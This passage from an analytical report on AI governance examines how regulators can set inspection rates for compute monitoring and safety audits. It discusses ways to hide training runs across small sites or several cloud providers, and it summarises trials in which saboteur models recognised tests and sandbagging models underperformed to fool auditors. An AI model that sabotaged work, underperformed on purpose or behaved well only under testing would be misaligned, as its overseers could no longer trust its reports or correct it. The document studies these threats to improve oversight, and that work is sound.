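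Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate what this would cost. Each site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration threshold proposed, and the run can last about two years. The last two columns of the table are an illustration based on invented discovery rates. They show the chance that at least one site is discovered within two years if each site independently has a 0.1 or 1 percent chance of discovery per year.

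| Calculations in the run | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model | Exposure at 0.1% a year | Exposure at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 7% | 50% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 71% | nearly 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

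Splitting a run across small sites to avoid inspection looks easy at the lower thresholds. Thirty-four small sites could blend in with other buildings, and $31 million is little for a leading developer, though it is about three times the cost of doing the same work in one place. Encrypted traffic of less than 40 megabits a second would not attract attention. Inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

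The case is much weaker at 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the state laws. The developer has to buy 75,000 chips, install them at 4,706 addresses and keep everyone involved quiet. A small site lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. The resulting model is about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. These figures do not seem to support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models.

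The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They could overstate what an evader can do, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, about 200 times fewer than 10²⁶, and the experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency factors involved at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough good training data and is willing to wait two years, though each extra month adds to the risk of exposure. The estimates could instead understate what an evader can do, because the published run did better than was assumed in the simulator and laboratories are still improving the methods.

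Scher and Thiergart regarded limits on data connections as an especially promising way to stop separate groups of chips from training together. Rahman, writing later, considers them too easy to evade. In Rahman's simulator, cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, so a limit would work very well if someone could enforce it. The two views may differ because they concern different places. Inspectors can enforce a limit at a declared data centre, where they can see the cables, but not in thousands of rented rooms with ordinary broadband. For those, Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and requiring owners to register small clusters with a lot of memory. Chip tracking works particularly well here because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips.

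An evader could also rent chips from several cloud companies. Suppose ten companies each report any customer that rents more than 1,000 chips. A customer who rents 900 from each has 9,000 chips, and nobody reports it. Checks on customers' identity and purpose do not depend on a compute threshold, according to Ansari's summary of a game-theoretic analysis of compute monitoring published by RAND, an American research institute. If the companies share what they learn, the regulator can add the ten accounts together.

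The RAND analysis also suggests recognising AI work by the proportion of multiply-and-add operations among a chip's instructions. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs like power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy when customers were not trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to disguise it. A customer who wants to hide a training run could also choose the provider with the weakest checks.

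### Spot checks or continuous verification

Some proposals would have inspectors and instruments watch declared chips almost continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten describe continuous access for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and constant measurement of power and network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states need verification that can withstand deliberate cheating if a secret violation could give one of them a strategic advantage, and that totals such as the number of calculations in a run would not be enough. Ansari accepts a lower standard for the hardware, modelled on nuclear inspections, under which it should make tampering evident but need not prevent it.

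Spot checks cost less and give inspectors less chance to spy, so a government might accept them where it would refuse continuous access.

Existing practice suggests that inspection rates depend on more than whether the parties are rivals. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The plants' owners are not foreign rivals, and the government can punish them, but one serious failure could do enormous damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds rival states and gives them the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice. No state has used that right, though routine inspections continue.

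The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much harm one undetected violation does. Suppose continuous monitoring costs $200 million a year more than spot checks and raises the chance of detecting a violation from 90 to 99 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone attempts a violation, the extra monitoring has a 0.45 percent chance each year of catching one that spot checks would miss. It is worth the money only if such a violation would do more than about $44 billion of harm if undetected. A few hundred smuggled chips would probably not do that much harm by themselves, but a secret training run could do far more if it gave one state a lasting military lead or produced a system its developers could not control.

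This calculation leaves out deterrence, which matters more for companies than for states. A company that expects a large fine may never attempt the violation, even if the chance of detection is only 90 percent. No court can fine a major power, so the other parties' main response is to catch up or leave the agreement, and both require early warning. This is a reason for closer monitoring between states, but a weaker one where a violation brings only a small advantage, because late discovery then does the other parties little harm.

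People who expect AI capabilities to spread gradually, with no single model giving anyone a decisive lead, can reasonably rely on surprise visits and random samples. Those who think one run could be decisive need a continuous record of what large clusters do and a way to stop a run within days. If that record is complete and the developer cannot alter it, auditors can save money by testing only a random sample as the record comes in, since a large forbidden run would fill enough of the record for auditors to find it in a small sample.

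## Setting inspection rates for safety audits

Once auditors inspect every frontier developer each year, as Illinois will require from 2028, the chance of catching a violation depends on how much of each developer's work they examine and how well.

### An audit of one claim in ten

Suppose a developer makes 200 safety claims a year. Some concern tests ("we measured this model's ability to help with cyberattacks before release"), and others concern security or staff procedures. The yearly audit examines 20 of the claims at random, with a detection power of 0.5. For any one false claim,

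p = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With a fresh sample every year, the auditors would need 14 years to have an even chance of catching a claim that stayed false the whole time. But if a careless developer made ten false claims among the 200, the auditors would have about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one in the first year. The penalty would have to be $400 million to deter a single false claim worth $20 million.

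A regulator that finds this too weak could ask for more visits, closer examination or a better choice of claims to check. The table compares these options, assuming that ten of the 200 claims are critical, meaning that a false one could hide a serious danger.

| Yearly audit | Chance of catching a false critical claim | Chance of catching any other false claim | Penalty that deters a false critical claim worth $20 million |
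|---|---|---|---|
| One visit, 20 random claims, d = 0.5 | 5% | 5% | $400 million |
| Four visits, the same 20 claims and the same checks | 5% | 5% | $400 million |
| Four visits, 20 new claims each time, d = 0.5 | 20% | 20% | $100 million |
| One visit, 20 random claims, d = 0.9 | 9% | 9% | $222 million |
| One visit, all 10 critical claims and 10 others, d = 0.5 | 50% | 2.6% | $40 million |
| One visit, all 10 critical claims and 10 others, d = 0.9 | 90% | 4.7% | $22 million |

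The second row assumes that auditors who miss a false claim once will miss it again when they repeat the same check. Examining every critical claim makes the audit ten times as likely to catch a false one, without increasing the total number of claims examined. But someone other than the developer has to decide which claims are critical, and the auditors have to examine a random sample of the other claims too.

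### What auditors can sample

Auditors can draw samples from at least five kinds of material, and a review of documents alone would miss something in each.

| Material | What auditors can do with a sample | What they could miss by reading documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Re-run some tests and compare the results | Results that staff copied or selected |
| Security controls | Try to reach the model's files without permission | A control that exists only in the policy |
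| Internal deployments | Compare the list of models in use with computing records | A model missing from the list |
| Decision logs | Trace a release from the test result to the sign-off, and interview those involved | A decision that staff made first and justified later |
| The model itself | Test it, examine its internal activity or retrain it | Behaviour that no record describes |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts evidence by how close it is to actual conduct. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, describes what a company intends. Procedural information describes how its controls should work. Operational information, from interviews and incident records, shows how staff use them. Technical information includes logs, code and models. An auditor who sees only structural and procedural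 information can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether anyone follows it.

Their example is Equifax, an American credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers used them. An auditor who reads only policies has a detection power close to zero for a violation like this, even with monthly visits.

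Auditors can also have deep access to the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well while leaving its training systems and stored models exposed. A thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards that the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a developer could lower d by refusing access.

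### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same name can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. They also made the cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
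| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
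| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

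They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and perhaps AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon.

The levels don't specify values of d, but they help a regulator decide between depth and frequency. Two AAL-1 audits cost roughly as much as one AAL-2 audit. Suppose a developer ran a test ten times and reported only the best result. If an AAL-1 audit has a 10 percent chance of exposing this and an AAL-2 audit has a 50 percent chance (both figures are invented), two AAL-1 audits have at most a 19 percent chance of exposing it.

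Both recommended levels rely on some good faith from the company, which weakens them as deterrents. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are therefore least likely to catch a developer that sets out to deceive its auditors, and the gain from a violation is also likely to be largest when the deception is deliberate. Brundage and colleagues make the same point and reserve the higher levels for cases where the incentive to cut corners is strong.

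### How often to repeat each check

Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of audit, whose findings go out of date at different speeds. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways around its safeguards and the developer soon replaces it. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest and cost least to obtain.

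Model audits are better timed to releases than to the calendar. One estimate puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. If an auditor examines the current model once a year on a random day, the developer will replace it 55 days later on average, so the findings will describe the newest model for about 15 percent of the year. Auditing each model at its release would require roughly three audits a year and would keep the findings current.

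Their paper concerns internal audit, in which a company's own auditors, or outside specialists working with them, report to its board. It considers four frequencies:

- Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas. They suit governance and stable systems.
- Semi-annual or quarterly audits suit the fastest-changing risks, or the period after a serious incident. Few companies do them even in dangerous industries, because one formal audit can take several weeks.
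- Ad hoc reviews respond to an unexpected event and give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.
- Continuous auditing uses software to check logs and controls all the time. It needs expensive infrastructure, and somebody has to audit the software.

Someone must also keep the audit plan up to date. The professional standards that Gomez and colleagues cite require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely, but by November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer would have been checking for the wrong risks by winter.

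More frequent audits also take up more of safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues expect repeated requests for interviews and documents to wear staff down, and recommend quarterly audits only for selected areas. Brundage and colleagues make a similar division for external audits, between periodic reviews of governance, reviews of training runs and releases as they happen, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change from day to day.

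An internal auditor can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, but outsiders have less reason to believe the results. An external auditor could make the results more credible by repeating a random sample of the internal checks, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

### Examining the model itself

Some violations would not appear in the records because the developer doesn't know about them. For example, a model might behave well in tests but sabotage work when the developer's staff use it. Two trials give an idea of how well auditors can detect such problems by examining the model.

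In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent then put the five models through simulated tasks based on about 700 starting instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to read the results and give a verdict on each model.

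The human auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 percent, and the chance for each harmless model below 50 percent. The automated agent would have identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall report, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The auditor found these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

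An average can hide such evidence. Suppose 1,980 transcripts have a mean score of 2 out of 10 for worrying behaviour and another 20 score 10. The overall mean is 2.08, too small a rise to stand out, but anyone who read the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would see the sabotage. How an auditor samples the output of an automated test can therefore matter as much as how many tests the software runs.

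Catching all three saboteurs in the trial is limited evidence about the detection power, d. An auditor with a detection power of only 37 percent would still catch all three about one time in 20. The automated agent caught one of the three, which is compatible with almost any detection power from 1 to 91 percent. The task was made easier because the saboteurs had no training in hiding from auditors, but harder because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with a released model.

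Concealment was the point of the other trial. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained models to underperform on purpose in certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and another team tried to work out which of five models were doing so. The second team used ten methods of three broad types:

- Black-box methods use only what the model writes. They had very little success, because the first team could train a model to imitate a weaker one closely.
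- White-box methods look at the model's internal activity. They did better until the first team added harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, that set off false alarms.
- Training-based methods teach the model to do the task and see how much it improves. A single worked example from the test in question restored full performance every time. But harmless models improved too, so the method removed underperformance more reliably than it revealed it.

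The most useful methods need access that outside evaluators often lack. An auditor who can only send questions to a model might have a detection power near zero for underperformance, while one allowed to retrain the model could at least measure its actual capabilities. The underperformance was artificial, though, and the institute suggests that a model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to do so.

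A saboteur model in Anthropic's trial did reason this way. When an employee in a simulated task demanded an unauthorised release, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was a test and noted that refusing would build trust for later sabotage. It then refused, so its intent was visible in its reasoning but not in its actions.

A model that recognises a test lowers d for every test of the same kind. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a model can recognise a certain kind of test and so always behaves well in it. If it can't, each test has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. Ten tests then have a 58 percent chance of exposing the model, and a thousand tests have a 60 percent chance. An auditor who wrongly treated the ten tests as independent would calculate an 86 percent chance. Adding a different method, with an independent 40 percent chance of exposing the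 model, would raise the overall chance from 60 to 76 percent. After a fair number of similar tests, the rest of the budget is better spent on other evidence, such as records of what the model did in real use.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw a model shortly before its release. When METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the finished model and a version without guardrails, read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. This kind of access helps auditors measure what a model can do, but they learn little from it about whether the company follows its own procedures.

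In September 2026, after that summer's security incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

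An evaluator who stays on site can raise both r and d. They have some chance of hearing about a two-week lapse that a yearly visitor would probably miss, and staff can point out problems that the evaluator would not have thought to sample. But someone who works beside the same people for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, so a regulator should rotate evaluators or have a second team repeat some of their work.

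By late November, OpenAI had turned its promise into short pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to subvert human control, in training, in tests and in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
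- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

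Apollo's team will have about 500 working days, a large increase over the 18 spent on site investigating the summer's most serious incident. Three outside researchers spent six days each on that investigation, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

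The assessors have much narrower access than an employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This restriction reduces w, the chance that a violation comes to light without an inspection, because an employee with something to report would have to do so with the employer involved.

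OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo has also kept some useful rights under its terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may remove confidential details from a report but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers will at least learn where the audit had gaps.

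The same commentary welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most serious gap for a regulator. The assessors may reach AAL-2 depth on their chosen subjects, but the inspection rate for skipped tests or ignored release rules would be zero.

Anthropic's arrangements were less settled when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described them in October. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that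 it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms, which would seem to include Faculty. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which adds to the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor.

### Inspecting the auditors

A regulator that relies on private auditors needs a way to check them. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States set up the PCAOB under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and check whether the auditors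 gathered enough evidence for their conclusions.

Research suggests that inspecting auditors improves their audits. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect them and some in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about their clients' survival, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm then gave more clients a failing opinion. The extra failing opinions went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the auditors seem to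 have become more accurate, not just more severe.

These studies support inspecting auditors, but they don't establish how often to do it. The firms that the PCAOB inspects every year are also the largest, so a simple comparison with firms inspected every three years couldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of size. Yearly inspection has not eliminated poor work. PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

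An AI regulator would oversee so few auditors that it could visit all of them every year and repeat a sample of each one's work.

How a government rewards auditors also affects whether they do good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually copy whatever strategies earn the most. Auditors choose between expensive, effective methods and cheap methods that detect nothing. AI companies see this choice before they decide whether to develop safely. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only when their auditor uses effective methods.

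If a government pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies, good auditors cannot recover their costs, because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor and there is nobody to catch. The auditors then switch to cheaper methods, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova recommends paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

As a simplified example, suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and the government pays $3 million per audit. A careful auditor keeps $2 million after the extra cost. A careless auditor loses the payment if the government discovers the failure, which happens with probability v, and so expects $3 × (1 − v) million. Careful work pays better only if v is more than one-third. If an oversight body repeats 20 percent of the checks and recognises a failure 60 percent of the time,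 v is only 12 percent, and the payment would have to exceed $8.3 million. The threat of losing accreditation, and with it years of future work, could make careful audits worthwhile at a lower payment.

Bova's results are weaker when the market has about ten AI companies instead of 50, and fewer than ten companies are at the frontier. The rewards can also slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low. The model assumes that every company must have an auditor, which few places require so far.

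### Developers that can refuse

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, and that the steps are voluntary. A developer could satisfy that wording with either an AAL-1 or an AAL-3 audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

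The break-even calculation assumes that a developer must either comply or violate. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer can also leave, so stricter enforcement may reduce compliance. *Selective Incentives*, a preliminary draft by Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, shows this with a small example. Firms gain either 1.5 or 0.5 from taking part in a regulated activity, and their compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The regulator judges a firm's conduct correctly three times in four, so it wrongly punishes a quarter of the firms that comply.

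With a penalty of 1, half the high-gain firms comply and half violate, while a quarter of the low-gain firms comply and the rest stay out. Doubling the penalty makes all the high-gain firms comply, but every low-gain firm stays out because the risk of a wrongful penalty offsets its entire gain. The table gives the result for an industry of 20 high-gain and 80 low-gain firms.

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
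|---|---|---|
| Firms that comply | 30 | 20 |
| Firms that violate | 10 | 0 |
| Firms that stay out | 60 | 80 |

The firms that the higher penalty drives out had all been complying. A higher inspection rate can have the same effect. If the penalty is 2 and the regulator inspects half the firms, each firm faces the same expected losses as it would if the penalty were 1 and every firm were inspected. Raising the inspection rate to cover every firm, with the penalty still at 2, moves the industry from the first column to the second.

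In this example, the problem would disappear if the regulator made no mistakes, because half the low-gain firms would then comply at either penalty. A deeper audit can therefore deter violations without driving out honest developers, if it is more likely to catch a false claim and less likely to reject a true one. More frequent shallow audits produce more wrongful findings.

In the model, a firm that stays out gives up the regulated activity. AI differs in an important way, because a developer that refuses a voluntary audit can go on building AI. The developer therefore gives up less by refusing than the firm does by staying out, and the refusal is worse for the public.

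Voluntary schemes also limit the penalty, because a developer will leave rather than accept a penalty larger than the cost of leaving. Suppose leaving would cost it $20 million in lost contracts and goodwill. The audit in the opening example, with a p of 0.05, could then deter only false claims worth less than $1 million. With a p of 0.5, it could deter those worth up to $10 million. A finding that the auditor had already published would do additional damage that the developer could not avoid by leaving, which is one reason control over publication matters so much in the negotiations.

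Where audits are compulsory, they can improve when weak audit firms leave the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left after Sarbanes-Oxley. These firms had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients moved to stricter auditors. This worked because listed companies still had to be audited.

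A government without such a law can make leaving more expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require audits of the AI they buy, with stronger requirements in areas such as defence and health. If these requirements raised the cost of leaving from $20 million to $200 million, an audit with a p of 0.5 could deter a false claim worth up to $100 million.

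## Checking whether the inspection rate is working

Suppose the two inspectors open 20 of the 100 test files and find skipped tests in three. About a quarter of the opened files had skipped tests if the inspectors' detection power is 0.6, but about three-quarters did if it is 0.2. A fall in findings from one year to the next may mean that developers are running more tests or that they are hiding the skipped ones better. Under the old audit system in Gujarat, auditors reported far less pollution than engineers measured, so a regulator that trusted those audits would have thought its programme was working.

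### What a clean inspection proves

Let v be the regulator's estimate, before any inspection, of the chance that a developer is breaking a rule. If the violation continues and the inspections are independent, the chance that it exists after n clean inspections is

v(1 − d)^n / (v(1 − d)^n + 1 − v).

If v is 30 percent and detection power is 0.3, the chance of a violation is still about 13 percent after three clean inspections. The table shows how this chance depends on detection power. In the last column, inspectors repeat a check that catches the same three in ten kinds of violation every time and always misses the rest.

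| Clean inspections | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.3, same check repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 24% | 13% | 3% | 23% |
| 6 | 19% | 5% | 0.2% | 23% |

The regulator seldom knows d, the chance that an inspection detects a violation. If it thinks 0.1 and 0.6 are equally likely, then after three clean inspections the chance of a violation is 14 or 15 percent, and the chance that d is only 0.1 has risen from 50 to 56 percent. That rise is small because a compliant developer passes whether the inspectors are good or bad.

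A developer that skipped a test and still passed inspection learns much more. If it starts with the same even odds that the inspectors are weak, its estimate of that probability rises to 69 percent after one pass and 92 percent after three. A compliant developer learns nothing from passing about how well the inspectors detect violations, so poor inspections weaken deterrence most among developers that are already breaking the rules.

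### Missed audits and the capacity trap

Firms also learn from whether an audit takes place at all. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, modelled a firm with a reputation for honesty and an inspector with a reputation for vigilance. A later version, *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, adds the possibility that the inspector lacks the capacity to carry out many audits, perhaps because it is short of staff. In each period, the firm sees only whether an audit happens and what it finds. The "silence" in the title is a run of periods without an audit.

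In the model, a missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector lacks capacity, and a clean audit makes it think this less likely, because an inspector with enough staff is more likely to turn up. A clean audit lowered the firm's opinion of the inspector in the example above, but it cannot do so here because Lukyanov assumes that the firm already knows d.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, an inspector audits in 2 percent of periods if it lacks capacity, and in 80 percent if it has capacity and works hard. Suppose the firm initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to have or lack capacity, and assumes that a capable inspector always works hard. It then expects an audit 41 percent of the time. A firm that ignores the future does equally well by complying or violating if the audit rate is 22 percent. One period without an audit cuts the expected rate to 15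 percent, which is too low to deter such a firm. A second cuts it to 5 percent, and a clean audit would then raise it to about 51 percent.

In what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, firms break the rules because they expect few audits, even though a capable inspector is already working as hard as it can. Extra effort helps only if it produces an audit that the firm can see.

The model is theoretical, and its main proof shows that the trap can happen, not that it is likely. In the same example, with fairly patient players, a violation is guaranteed only with a run of up to 575 missed audits. Violations could start much earlier, but the theorem does not establish when.

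In the model, deterrence also holds up better under a dependable inspector than under an erratic one with the same average audit rate. If the firm thought the rate was either 30 or 52 percent, the average would still be 41 percent, but one missed audit would lower the expected rate only to 39 percent. A regulator that expects its staffing to vary could therefore protect deterrence by guaranteeing a modest number of audits before it plans any extra ones.

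Incomplete records can make the trap hard to see from outside. Suppose a legislature thinks there is an even chance that a firm complies and an even chance that the inspector lacks capacity, then learns only that no violation was found that year. With the audit rates above, a detection power of 0.9 and a noncompliant firm that always violates, the probability that the firm complies and the probability that the inspector lacks capacity both rise to 61 percent. The regulator should therefore publish how many audits it planned, carried out and missed, as well as what it found.

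### Separating compliance from weak detection

Inspection records alone can sometimes separate the two explanations. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, treated violation and detection as two unknowns to estimate together. In simplified form,

P(finding) = V(x) × D(z),

where V is the probability of a violation, given characteristics x of the firm, and D is the probability that the inspection detects it, given characteristics z of the inspection. An analyst could apply the method as follows:

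1. Record the result of every inspection, including the clean ones, with details of the firm, the inspector and the time spent.
2. Find something that affects detection but not violation. Assigning inspectors by lot provides this, since a firm can't behave differently because of an inspector it doesn't yet know it will get.
3. Choose the functions V and D that make the recorded pattern of findings and clean results most likely.
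4. Use V to estimate how many violations there were, including those that inspectors missed.

If one inspector reports violations in 30 percent of randomly assigned files and another in 10 percent, the first is probably about three times as good at detecting them. But the true violation rate could still be 30 percent, with the first inspector catching every violation, or 60 percent, with the first inspector catching half. To tell which, the analyst needs assumptions about the shape of V and D, or a separate measurement of detection power. Economists have applied the method to American tax returns, allowing for differences between examiners, to estimate the evasion that audits missed.

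The method needs many inspections. If two inspectors have finding rates of 30 and 10 percent, each would have to open about 62 files for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At ten files a year, that would take about six years.

Random audits give a baseline that does not depend on how well the regulator picks its targets. If 20 targeted inspections produce eight findings and 20 random ones produce two, the best estimate is that inspectors would find something in about 10 percent of all files. A later fall in targeted findings might only mean that developers have learned what attracts inspectors, but a fall in random findings points to better compliance, provided that inspectors are still as likely to detect violations. Small samples make such a fall hard to confirm. Inspectors would need about 200 random items before and another 200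 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the finding rate from 20 to 10 percent. They could draw that many items from activity logs, but not from 100 test files a year.

Someone can measure detection power directly by planting violations and counting how many the inspectors find. A trusted employee of the developer might insert ten test files with copied results, keep a sealed list of them, and remove them after the inspection. If the inspectors find six, the estimate of d is 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.88. Finding 24 out of 40 narrows the interval to roughly 0.43 to 0.75. The trials of model auditors used this method, with saboteur models as the planted violations. Such estimates are probably too high for deliberate violations, because a developer with millions of dollars at stake will hide a real violation more carefully than an employee hides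 a test one.

A second inspection can be used to estimate how many violations both teams missed. Suppose one team finds six bad files, and a second team independently examines the same files and finds five, including three that the first team found. The first team caught three of the second team's five, so its detection power is about 0.6. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The teams found eight different bad files between them, so about two remain. But if the batch also contained ten forgeries that neither team could recognise, the overlap would be the same and the estimate would still be ten, although the true total would be about 20. The second team should therefore use a different method from the first. The repeat readings in Gujarat were also second inspections.

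None of these methods shows whether a higher inspection rate would change behaviour. To find out, the regulator has to vary the rate deliberately and announce the change beforehand. It could raise the rate from 20 to 40 percent for a randomly chosen half of the test categories and leave the other half alone. It should then compare findings per file opened, since opening twice as many files will usually produce more findings even if nobody's conduct has changed. If 10 files used to produce two findings and 20 files now produce four, the extra inspections have corrected more faults without deterring any. If 20 files produce only two, deterrence may be the reason, but a developer could also have moved its violations to the categories with the lower rate.

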